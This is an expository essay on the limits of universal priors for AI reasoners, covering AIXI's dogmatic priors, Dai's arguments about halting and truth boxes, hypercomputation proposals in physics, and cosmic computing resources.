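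### An agent that never tests its own fears

The aliens decided whether to offer trials, but agents often control what evidence they see. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent, can have a prior that keeps it from ever collecting the evidence it needs.

Leike and Hutter start from any policy that a program could follow, such as "never buy anything from aliens". They describe a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever if it does anything else. They call this permanent zero reward "hell". Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on that world and a small share on the usual mixture of all computable worlds.

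Suppose total future reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the usual mixture has 1/101 of the weight. If the agent breaks the rule, it expects 0 from the hell world and at most 1 from the usual mixture, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it follows the rule, both give the same reward, say 0.02. Following the rule is then the better choice, so the agent settles for 2 per cent of the possible reward and never tries an alternative that might bring all of it.

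Experience cannot correct this, because the hell world and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations for an agent that follows the rule. The 1 per cent therefore stays at 1 per cent. The agent forecasts its own future as well as an agent with the usual prior would. It is wrong only about what would happen if it broke the rule, which it never does.

For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy would earn, whether or not the environment is computable. In a world with real halting boxes, an AI with such a prior could do about as well as someone who never buys one. This can also happen when the boxes are computable, since the agent refuses to experiment even though the dogmatic prior gives every computable world some weight. Adding uncomputable worlds to the prior would not fix the problem, because, as Leike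 and Hutter note, any Bayesian mixture of worlds that respond to actions is vulnerable if someone can choose the weights freely.

They did choose the weights to produce this behaviour, and they say that the universal machines behind such priors should count as unnatural. A more balanced prior would also include worlds where breaking the rule brings lasting rewards. But nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural universal machine, and Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable worlds. AIXI's usual claim to optimality does not help either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI earns the most reward on average across computable worlds weighted by its prior, but not necessarily the most in each one. AIXI therefore still meets that standard in full when its prior is dogmatic.

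The threat depends on hell being permanent. Leike and Hutter show that an agent's behaviour approaches the best possible if its prior contains only worlds in which it can always recover from mistakes and it looks further and further ahead. Caring only about the next reward can also remove the threat, and AIXI then succeeds at predicting sequences. If it also cares about later rewards, a dogmatic prior can lead it to predict only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

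### The cost of experimenting

Predictors that learn from data have a similar weakness, and their priors need not be dogmatic. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies a model trained to imitate an ideal mixture while some fixed policy chooses the actions. Training corrects the model's predictions only in situations which that policy reaches. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, then for any other plan

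error in estimated value ≤ d + √((ln 2) × c × e ÷ 2).

Here e is the model's average excess log loss per training episode, in bits, c is a limit on how many times more often the plan reaches a situation than the training policy did, and d is the probability that the plan reaches a situation beyond that limit. With e = 0.001 and c = 10, a plan that stays within the limit has an error of at most about 0.06. If no training episode included buying an alien box, d is 1 for a plan that starts by buying one, and the bound puts no useful limit on that plan's error. The error can go in either direction, so an AI could buy a worthless box or refuse a good one. Suwandi warns that a planner tends to favor options its model overrates.

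One remedy is to make the agent experiment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The dogmatic agent in the example would then act on the usual mixture about once in a hundred draws, and could learn that breaking the rule was harmless.

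But an experiment can be irreversible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a proof that any agent guaranteed to eventually become optimal must at some point try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Such an AI would eventually buy the halting box, but it would also buy anything else the aliens sold, even if it was destructive.

An agent that can do nothing when it is unsure still faces this difficulty. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, models a learner that can abstain and whose mistakes may be irreparable. If everything the learner meets is very unlike its past experience, it cannot explore safely, and no method can guarantee that its average loss per decision, compared with the best policy, shrinks to zero. The first offer of an alien box is such a case, unless the aliens allow a harmless trial.

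Ebtekar and Cohen propose leaving the experiments to trusted mentors, who could be people or other AI systems. Their agent's prior allows for a very large negative reward that never occurs in practice, so after a history of good rewards the agent avoids anything new. It gives control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low, and also at random times, less and less often. They prove that in the long run the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if the possible negative reward is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause any event that a short program can recognise.

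The agent treats new opportunities the same way as new dangers. If a mentor is willing to try an alien box, the agent can learn from the result, but if no mentor would, the agent will not buy one either. The performance guarantee also assumes that the agent's prior gives the true world some probability, so it does not cover a world with a real halting oracle.

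## Why no single prior can include every possibility

In 2005, Dai concluded that a wider prior, the most obvious remedy for the AI in the story, only moves the problem up a level. The AI's designers could replace the ordinary universal machine with a stronger one that has a halting oracle attached, and weight that machine's programs by length as before. A short program would then describe the aliens' box, and the AI could come to believe in it. But no oracle machine can determine which oracle machines eventually halt, because the usual proof still works when every program in it can consult the oracle. If the aliens return with a box that can determine this, the AI with the wider prior gives the new box probability zero. A prior based on an even stronger machine would fail in the same way on the box after that.

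Dai next suggested basing the prior on a language that can define all of these machines, such as the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. Descriptions take the place of programs. If the alphabet has n symbols, a description l symbols long adds n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. A stop symbol at the end of each description keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. A description can define an object without giving a way to compute it. For example, "the list with a 1 for every program that stops and a 0 for every other" picks out the halting box's answers, and similar phrases pick out the answers of the stronger boxes.

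### Tarski's theorem and the truth box

Dai then noticed that this prior also excludes something: a box that correctly labels every sentence of set theory true or false. The reason is a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The proof resembles the liar paradox:

1. Suppose the language contains a formula True(k), which holds exactly when sentence number k is true.
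2. A rich language can number its own sentences, and it contains sentences that refer to their own numbers. One of these, S, is equivalent to "True does not hold of the number of S".
3. If S is true, then True does not hold of it, so S is not true. If S is not true, then True does not hold of it, which is what S asserts, so S is true.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so the language has no such formula.

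A complete description of the truth box's answers would be this kind of formula. The language therefore can't describe the box, and the prior gives the box no weight. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Dai, 2012) applies the argument to priors based on second-order logic, which has sentences about all properties of objects as well as about the objects themselves. Dai's objection is the same as for the halting box.

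### An object that each prior underrates

Dai's other argument, which does not depend on the choice of language, adapts Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words" seems to define that number in nine words.

Take any prior P over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. In this notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Such an x must exist, because at most 3^^^3 numbers can each have a probability of at least 1/3^^^3. But the definition of x is itself a short description of x. A prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does, so P is not a universal prior. Switching to another prior changes x, but the argument still applies.

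Some readers objected that the description of x has to include a description of P, which might be long. But even if describing P took a billion bits, x should get a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000,000), which is still vastly more than 1/3^^^3.

In the 2009 discussion, Demski asked whether the paradox depended on assuming that only the length of a description should determine probability. Dai replied with a version based on dominance, the property behind the log-loss bound. P dominates another prior P′ if P never gives anything less than some fixed fraction of the probability that P′ gives it. Dai builds a P′ that P does not dominate:

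1. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, find the smallest number x_n to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n.
2. Let P′ give x_n a probability of 1/3^n. These probabilities add up to at most one half.
3. Let P′ give every other number c times its old probability, with c chosen to make the total 1.

For n = 2, 3^^^2 is about 7.6 trillion and 3^2 is 9, so P′ gives x_2 more than 847 billion times the probability that P does. If x_2 occurs, P loses at least 39 bits more than P′. For n = 3, the ratio is an exponential tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, divided by 27. No constant bounds P's extra loss relative to P′ for every n.

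Demski suspected that x was not well defined, because its definition seemed to involve every level of Tarski's hierarchy, a series of languages that each define truth for the one below. Dai answered that for any particular well-defined P, x is at most one level above P. Demski's difficulty arises only when someone tries to talk about all priors at once. Similarly, Sterkenburg reports that Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can match all the others still works when every predictor has a halting oracle, and at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of oracles.

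### Whether the excluded devices deserve any probability

Several commenters on Dai's 2012 post thought the Solomonoff prior was right to give x almost no probability. They thought a phrase is not a description of x in the relevant sense if nobody can use it to compute x. To find x, a program would have to confirm that the prior's value for x is below the threshold, but programs can only approximate that value from below, so they can never rule out that the estimate will later rise above the threshold. If a short program could find x, the prior would already have given x a high probability.

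Dai asked in response how anyone could be sure that uncomputable physics would not allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. One commenter answered that if such a device existed, we should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. That is a reasonable policy for people, but an AI with a fixed prior cannot change its definition after seeing the device, so the commenter has conceded Dai's point.

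Yudkowsky questioned whether the truth box could exist. Suppose the box is part of the universe and correctly answers every question about it. If someone asks the box whether it will answer "no" to this very question, both "yes" and "no" are wrong. No such box could exist, so its correct probability is zero.

Dai replied that his box answers questions only about the sentences of one particular logic, not about the universe. Since that logic cannot describe the box, nobody can ask it the paradoxical question. This seems right, and the halting box avoids contradiction in the same way. Yudkowsky's argument does rule out a box that answers every question, including those about itself, but a prior loses nothing by excluding such a box because it is contradictory.

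Yudkowsky then suggested a substitute that the logic could describe, a box that reports which sentences hold in every set within a chosen set theory. Dai gave a sentence on which he thought this box and the real truth box would disagree, and said he still wanted to consider the real one. Both said the subject was now beyond their expertise. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Tarski's theorem causes trouble for any attempt to talk about all formal languages, so the problem is not specific to induction. Dai agreed that the problem might be wider, but he was still looking for either a method that gives every such device some probability or a principled reason to give it zero.

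### Programs that correct themselves

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2000) includes more worlds by allowing programs to revise their output. The programs behind the Solomonoff prior cannot change a digit once they have printed it. Schmidhuber also considers programs that run forever and may change any digit, provided each digit changes only finitely many times. Mathematicians call the results computable in the limit.

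One of his examples is a universe whose apparent noise encodes the halting problem. The nth digit of the noise is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 otherwise. A self-correcting program can produce these digits by starting with all zeros, running every program in parallel, and changing a 0 to a 1 when the corresponding program stops. Every digit is eventually right, but there is no general way to tell when. The halting box therefore gets a weight above zero. The omega sheet also becomes much more probable. An ordinary program needs about 1,000 bits to print the sheet's thousand digits, but a self-correcting one needs only some fixed instructions and the number 1,000, which takes about 20 bits.

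Some self-correcting programs never settle on an output, and Schmidhuber proves that no self-correcting program can determine which ones, even if it may revise each answer finitely many times. If the aliens sold a box that could, a prior over this class would give it probability zero. The same result makes this prior impossible to approximate, so Schmidhuber also defines a smaller class in which a revision may only move the output later in alphabetical order. These programs always settle, they include the one for the halting box, and a computer can approximate a universal prior over them. But the estimates can move in either direction, so a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one.

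Approximating such priors can take longer than any computable limit. Schmidhuber added that if such a process generated the noise in our universe, it might be impossible to detect. He preferred a prior that favours worlds a computer can generate quickly, a move in the opposite direction from Dai's.

### Definitions that nobody can evaluate

The priors based on set theory or second-order logic include far more than Schmidhuber's, but they are harder to use. One commenter asked Dai whether the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1" should add to the weight of 0 or of 1. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the usual axioms neither prove nor refute it.

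Dai answered that the hypothesis has a definite truth value under the standard interpretation of second-order set theory, so the weight goes to whichever number is correct, even if nobody can find out which. An AI would have to be uncertain about the prior's own values. Dai compared this to deciding whether to look for a fast way to solve a class of hard problems before anyone has proved whether one exists. People make such decisions, and he hoped that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty would cover both cases.

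*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. It could help an AI work with a prior it cannot evaluate. But someone must first choose the language, and by Tarski's theorem that language cannot describe a box that correctly reports whether each of its statements is true.

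### A language that grows

Dai also considered giving the agent a base language and a procedure for extending it whenever the agent met something it could not describe concisely. An AI that encountered a truth box could then add a word meaning "true in the old language". Dai did not know what the procedure should be.

If the procedure is a program, growing the language does not avoid the problem. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Universal Prediction* that a method which adds hypotheses by a fixed rule is still a single fixed method. It already determines what the agent will predict next for every possible record of observations, so Putnam's argument applies to it as much as to an ordinary prior. Putnam preferred a method that tests whatever hypotheses scientists propose. His argument does not apply to that method, but only because the proposals come from outside it, and no program could generate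 all the proposals if they covered every computable pattern.

Running any of these priors on a real computer also removes much of the difference between them. To act, an AI has to stop refining its estimates. Sterkenburg notes that if a program decides when to stop, the result is just a computable predictor. Demski accepted in 2009 that a wider prior, once approximated by a computer, could not strictly dominate the Solomonoff prior. He still hoped it might have other advantages, such as recognising a halting oracle explicitly when the evidence was good enough.

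### Neth's dilemma

Approximating the Solomonoff prior also weakens it in computable worlds. Critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply to the first objection that priors based on different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, and to the second that computers can approximate the prior. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge.

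The convergence theorem requires the two priors to assign probability zero to the same events. Solomonoff priors do, but computable approximations may not. Putnam's argument shows that for every computable prior, there is an infinite computable sequence that the prior never predicts better than a coin toss would, and the prior gives the whole sequence probability zero. Another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability.

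Neth's simplest example is a prior that treats every digit as a fair coin toss. For this prior, Putnam's construction gives an endless row of zeros. Suppose a second prior gives a probability of one half to endless zeros and one half to coin tosses. After ten zeros, the second prior gives a 99.9 per cent probability that every later digit will also be zero, while the first still gives this no chance. More zeros bring the two closer to complete disagreement, even though they have the same data. Neither is a serious approximation to the Solomonoff prior, but Neth argues that serious approximations can disagree in the same way.

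Neth doubts that a physical system can have an uncomputable prior, which counts against the defence that the AI's real probabilities are the Solomonoff ones and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Designers could restore convergence by making all approximations exclude the same sequences, but they would be assuming that certain computable patterns never occur, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid.

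Neth shows only that convergence is not guaranteed. Two sensible approximations might never diverge on data from our world, and Putnam's sequences are artificial, since generating one involves running the predictor it defeats. But Neth's result means that two AIs designed to approximate the same ideal could exclude different hypotheses, and shared evidence might never bring them to agree.

### If some exclusion is unavoidable

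Dai's arguments show that every well-defined prior leaves out or underrates something, but not that there is any consistent hypothesis that every prior must leave out. Halting boxes, for example, are easy to include. An ideal reasoner could give 99 per cent of its probability to the Solomonoff prior and 1 per cent to a prior based on machines with halting oracles. By the dominance bound, its total loss would exceed that of the Solomonoff prior by at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, however long it went on predicting. The fact that every prior excludes something is therefore a poor reason to exclude halting boxes. For a real AI, the main drawback of adding hypotheses is the time and memory needed to work out what they predict.

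These limits apply to people too. Sterkenburg concludes from Putnam's argument that science either cannot discover some computable patterns or is itself uncomputable. If human reasoning is a computation, even a person willing to consider any box the aliens offer does not have a universal prior. But the person can add a hypothesis later, as Einstein did with general relativity. Whether an AI could do the same depends on how its designers let it revise its hypotheses.

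Designers cannot include every possibility, so they have to judge which exclusions could lead to serious losses. A prior may assign probability zero to both a truth box for set theory and a halting box, but the loss from excluding either depends on whether physics allows it and what someone could do with it.

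## Hypercomputation and other unusual physical resources

How much an AI loses by excluding the aliens' box depends on whether physics allows anything like it. For a buyer to profit from such a box, some law of nature must be uncomputable, a device must be able to exploit that law, and the buyer must be able to tell that the device works. Some of these conditions can hold without the others.

Suppose a kind of particle flies left with probability exactly omega, and right otherwise. This law is uncomputable, and the probability encodes answers to halting questions. But an experimenter can only estimate it by counting particles, and the error shrinks with the square root of the count, so reading n bits takes about 4^n particles. Reading 20 bits takes about a trillion particles and only settles whether programs of up to 20 bits halt. Reading 100 bits takes about 10^60 particles. A prior limited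 to computable worlds excludes such a law, but people living under it could gain very little from knowing about it.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The physical Church–Turing thesis, which is about what matter can do, rules out the aliens' box. The original Church–Turing thesis doesn't, because it is only about procedures that a person could follow. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the physical thesis. The boldest holds that every physical aspect of every real system is computable. A weaker one holds that a Turing machine can simulate every physical system. The most modest holds only that any function a physical computing system computes is a computable function. The omega particle violates the boldest version but gives little reason to doubt the most modest one, while the box violates all three. Nobody knows whether any of the three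 is true.

The thesis also depends on which physics is meant. In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi distinguish what a purely mathematical procedure can compute, what an idealised device could compute if one chosen physical theory were the whole truth, and what a device could compute in our universe given everything we know about it. Most proposals for hypercomputation concern the idealised device. Even most ordinary computable functions fail the standard for our own universe, since it may not last long enough to compute them.

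Etesi and Németi call the thesis an unprovable but refutable conjecture. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also points out that the physicist David Deutsch's version is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. The main support for it is that physicists have found no process that needs more than a Turing machine to simulate. The Bekenstein bound adds some support by limiting how many distinguishable states a system of a given size and energy can have. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere a metre across, the limit is about 10^43 bits. A device with finitely many states and computable rules can't solve the halting problem, however long it runs. But the bound does not make the rules themselves computable, and the omega particle needs hardly any states to follow uncomputable ones.

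In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) postulates that a form of the Solomonoff prior gives the actual chances of what any observer will see next, with no external world behind them. He proves that observers would then seem to live in a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. If he is right, the prior excludes nothing that an observer should expect to encounter. But the postulate assumes what is in dispute here, and an ordinary external world with computable laws would look the same.

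*Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity* (2026) proposes as an axiom of physics that no physical device can efficiently solve all the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. An AI that gave zero prior probability to violations of this axiom could not drop it in response to contrary experiments, as physicists can.

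### Running a computer forever in a finite time

A machine that took half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third and so on would finish infinitely many steps in one second. It could solve the halting problem by running any given program and seeing whether it stopped. No known mechanism speeds up like this, but in general relativity clocks on different paths can measure different elapsed times, which suggests using an ordinary computer and changing the path of the person waiting for its result.

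In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock while its entire path lies in the past of an event that an observer can reach in a finite time. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the observer reaches that event without receiving a signal, they know that the program never stops.

Etesi and Németi find such an arrangement around a rotating black hole, which has an outer horizon and an inner one. The computer circles outside the hole indefinitely. The observer falls through the outer horizon with carefully chosen angular momentum, avoids the ring-shaped singularity, and reaches the inner horizon after a finite time by their own clock. By then, light from the computer's entire infinite future could have reached the observer. If the computer used that time to check every theorem of standard set theory for a contradiction, the observer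 would learn whether the theory was consistent. Black holes that do not rotate have no such path. Etesi and Németi argue that the observer need not die to get the answer, but the observer can never bring it back out, so an AI would have to enter the hole to use it.

Quantum physics makes this much harder. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, note that black holes evaporate, so the hole would not last long enough unless something replaced the energy it loses. A bath of radiation at the hole's temperature would do this, but the computer would sit in the bath too. Given infinite time, it would almost surely meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime is roughly e^(E/T), where E is the energy it can survive and T is the temperature of the bath. For a hole of the Sun's mass and a computer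 that can withstand energies typical of room temperature, E/T is about five billion, so the expected lifetime is enormous but finite, and no finite run settles every halting question. Borsten and Kim also cite a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up.

They reach a similar result for anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that also has the Malament–Hogarth property, and they find that relativity can still stretch time enormously. In ordinary flat spacetime, someone who accelerated at one Earth gravity for 20 years by their own clock could meet a computer that had been running for about 29,000 years. The stretching is limited because a quantum effect makes an accelerating observer feel heat, which the observer must survive.

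Their case is strong but not a proof. It relies on several conjectures about quantum gravity, and it leaves out observers made purely of information, who could travel as light and experience no time on the way. An AI might be such an observer. It could get much the same benefit by switching itself off while a computer ran, but after any finite pause it would still have only the result of a finite run.

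Another objection, which does not involve quantum physics, is that Malament–Hogarth spacetimes are never globally hyperbolic, so the state of the universe at one time doesn't fix everything that happens later. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that realistic spacetimes are globally hyperbolic. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) uses the link between hypercomputation and the failure of global hyperbolicity in both directions, treating the power to compute beyond Turing machines as a sign that a spacetime is not globally hyperbolic.

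### Waves, perfect precision and time machines

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found uncomputability in the wave equation, one of the most familiar equations in physics. *The wave equation with computable initial data such that its unique solution is not computable* (1981) constructs a three-dimensional wave whose starting shape a program can calculate to any precision, but no program can do the same for the wave's shape one unit of time later.

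A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose the wave starts at rest and its height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a centre. If it travels at speed 1, its height at the centre at time 1 is

f(1) + f′(1),

where f′(1) is the slope of the starting shape at distance 1. Focusing therefore turns slope into height. Now run every program side by side. Whenever program n turns out to stop, at stage s of the run, add a ripple at distance 1 with a height of at most 2^(−s) and a slope there of 2^(−n). Late ripples are too low to matter much, so a program can calculate the shape to any given precision by running a limited number of stages. But a low ripple can be steep. The total slope has a binary 1 in place n exactly when program n stops, and at time 1 the wave delivers that number as a height at the centre.

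Nobody could build this wave, because if the first ripples were about a metre high, those added after stage 34 would be smaller than an atom, and any roughness in the starting shape would swamp their slopes. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that the later wave can be computed from a description of the earlier one that includes its slopes. The uncomputable number was therefore already present in the initial wave's slopes, which Pour-El and Richards' definition did not require a program to calculate.

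Martin Davis made the same complaint about hypercomputation in general in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). The paper discusses Hava Siegelmann's neural networks, which can compute things Turing machines can't when their connection strengths are real numbers of unlimited precision. Davis replied that the uncomputable outputs come from uncomputable numbers that Siegelmann had put into the networks. With computable strengths, the networks compute only what programs can. His argument rules out building an oracle from computable parts, but it leaves open whether nature contains an uncomputable number, which the aliens might have found. Continuous quantities are not evidence of such a number, because a program can take measurements of any precision and return equally precise predictions.

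Time travel would help for a different reason. In Deutsch's model, any state that enters a closed timelike curve (a path through spacetime that returns to its own past) must come out unchanged. The state may be a probability distribution, which avoids the paradox of a traveller who prevents their own journey. A programmer can set up the loop so that a consistent state is hard to compute, but the loop must still produce one.

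In *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016), Scott Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and Giulio Gueltrini use a closed timelike curve, a loop in time, to solve the halting problem. The loop holds a record of a program's run. On each pass, an unfinished record either gains one more step or goes back to the start, with equal probability, while a finished record stays as it is. If the program eventually stops, the only consistent state is the finished record, because every other record has some chance of turning into it. If the program never stops, the only consistent state gives the starting record probability 1/2, the one-step record 1/4, and so on. Someone who reads the loop once therefore learns whether the program stops.

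The loop must be able to hold a record of any length. Aaronson and Watrous showed in 2009 that if the loop's size grows only moderately with the size of the question, the computer solves exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. That would be an extraordinary resource, but everything it computed would still be computable, and no one has found a closed timelike curve.

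### An argument that reality is not algorithmic

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that nature must be uncomputable, whatever devices people can build. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a finite list of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. It also cannot define its own truth, by Tarski's theorem, or prove any sufficiently complex statement, by a theorem of Chaitin's. They conclude that a complete description of reality needs something more, which they model as a list of truths that no program could generate. They also conclude that the universe is not a simulation, since a simulation would be a program.

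They cite undecidable problems in physics as evidence. For example, no program can always determine from a description of a quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that they have confused what a theory can prove with what a process can do. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Some questions about the grid's eventual fate are undecidable, yet any computer can run the game, because computing the next state never requires answering those questions. To show that nature is uncomputable, one would need a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

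This objection seems decisive. An ordinary laptop is certainly computable, yet it also raises undecidable questions, since nobody can tell in general whether the programs on it will stop. The theorem about energy gaps concerns infinitely large materials, and a computer with enough time could calculate the gap of any finite sample. Faizal and colleagues also draw on an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can see truths that no formal system proves. But people can be sure of those truths only if they are sure that the system is consistent, and a program that assumed this consistency could derive them too.

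Redden's reply also has a weakness, because it attributes the lack of any physically realisable hypercomputer to the Church–Turing thesis, whose physical form is in question. The lack of evidence for such a machine is a better reason to doubt that one is physically possible.

### What a run of correct answers supports

Suppose a box that might be an oracle keeps giving correct answers. No finite number of them can prove that it is an oracle, because some program gives the same finite list. A box that is wrong only where people cannot check would also get every checked answer right. A thousand correct answers therefore make it very likely that the box is one or the other, but the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the prior.

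*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) points out that finite experience never proves a physical theory and that several theories may fit the same experience equally well. Finite experience cannot prove that the laws of physics are computable either.

Correct answers can still be strong evidence against particular impostors. The short program that could answer a million halting questions has to wait for the last of the halting programs to stop, which might take longer than the age of the universe, while the aliens' box answers within an hour. An impostor could avoid the wait by storing answers in a table, but the Bekenstein bound limits the table's size, and if the buyers choose long programs at random, the table may lack the answers they need. A box that stays fast and accurate on hard, unpredictable questions is therefore unlikely to contain only an ordinary computer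 of familiar speed.

The buyers also need a way to check hard answers. If the box predicts that a program will stop, they can run the program, but it may not stop within their lifetimes. *MIP*=RE* (2020) proves that in principle a checker with modest computing power can test such a claim by questioning two provers who share entangled quantum particles and cannot communicate. The provers can pass every round if the program stops, but they pass each round with probability at most one half if it doesn't, so a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves a corresponding result for claims that a program never stops, under a different mathematical model of entanglement.

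The first test is severely limited in practice because honest provers may need more entanglement than any computable function of the program's length can bound. Otherwise, a program could solve the halting problem by searching all their strategies. Boxes of finite size would therefore eventually fail to prove some correct answers. Passing the test would confirm only that a particular program halts, not how the boxes reached that answer.

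Understanding how the device works may be a better way to gain confidence in it. People trust a calculator to add numbers that nobody has added before because they know how its circuits work. Similarly, Etesi and Németi hold that a device computes a function if an accepted physical theory and the device's design together imply that it does. An AI that had tested a theory in many other ways could trust a hypercomputer based on that theory after very few trials. The AI couldn't do this in Dai's example, because the aliens keep the box shut.

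### Large amounts of ordinary resources

An AI might also underestimate resources that are entirely computable, even though the Solomonoff prior allows for them.

The accelerating expansion of space puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that we could only ever affect things within about 16.5 billion light years of Earth, a region with roughly 20 billion galaxies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. He thought these could power about 10^85 computing operations, enough to simulate at least 10^58 human lives. An AI that planned only for the Milky Way, which has about a hundred billion stars, would account for only about one in two billion of the stars Bostrom counted as reachable.

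The AI could correct this mistake slowly without losing much. The edge of the reachable region moves inwards by about a light year each year, which reduces the region's volume by about one part in 5.5 billion. A delay of a million years would therefore lose about 0.02 per cent of the volume. The loss would be far greater if the AI had meanwhile committed itself never to expand.

The amount of computing those stars could support is less certain. The energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilisation could do about 10^30 times as much computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool from about 3 degrees above absolute zero to a minimum of around 10^(−30) degrees. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that computers need not release their waste heat into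 the background radiation. The universe already contains huge reservoirs that can absorb it at a rate that waiting does not improve, so most of the supposed gain disappears. An AI that accepted the first paper's argument might delay its computing for trillions of years with little benefit.

Unlimited computing would be even more valuable. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life could think infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy by slowing down and hibernating as the universe cooled. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman later objected that the scheme fails because accelerating expansion keeps the temperature from falling to zero. Their objection depends on the acceleration lasting forever, which nobody has established.

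Physicists have even considered making new universes. Edward Farhi and Alan Guth calculated in 1987 that a small region of extremely dense vacuum could inflate into one, but that by the classical laws it would have to begin from a singularity, which no laboratory could arrange. With Jemal Guven, they suggested in 1990 that quantum tunnelling might get round this. From outside, the new universe would look like a black hole, and its makers could never visit it or draw energy from it. Whether it counts as a resource therefore depends on whether the AI values what happens somewhere it can never observe. (The possibility of affecting larger universes through simulations raises similar questions.)

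### A computing limit that turned out to be false

Experts have been wrong about the limits of computing before. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis stated that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero. A better method might take fewer than 2^n steps, but the number would still grow exponentially with n.

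By assuming this hypothesis, or a stronger version called SETH, researchers derived limits on many other problems. *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, lists consequences for cryptography and data structures among them. Researchers are similarly confident in the related conjecture that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) agreed with Aaronson's remark that this conjecture would already be a law of nature in other sciences.

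In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, with a proof that a computer has checked. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as 2 to the power of a constant times

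n × log log n ÷ √(log n).

As n grows, log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. That contradicts the hypothesis and therefore SETH too, but it leaves P versus NP open. The limits that researchers derived from the two hypotheses may still hold, but those derivations no longer support them.

A reasoner could accept this result if it had given the hypothesis some chance of being false. Suppose it put that chance at 1 per cent. A computer-checked refutation had a 1 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis was false, and a one-in-a-million chance of appearing through some error if it was true. Once the refutation appears, the probability that the hypothesis is false rises to about 99 per cent. A reasoner that had started at zero would stay there and have to conclude that the proof checker was wrong.

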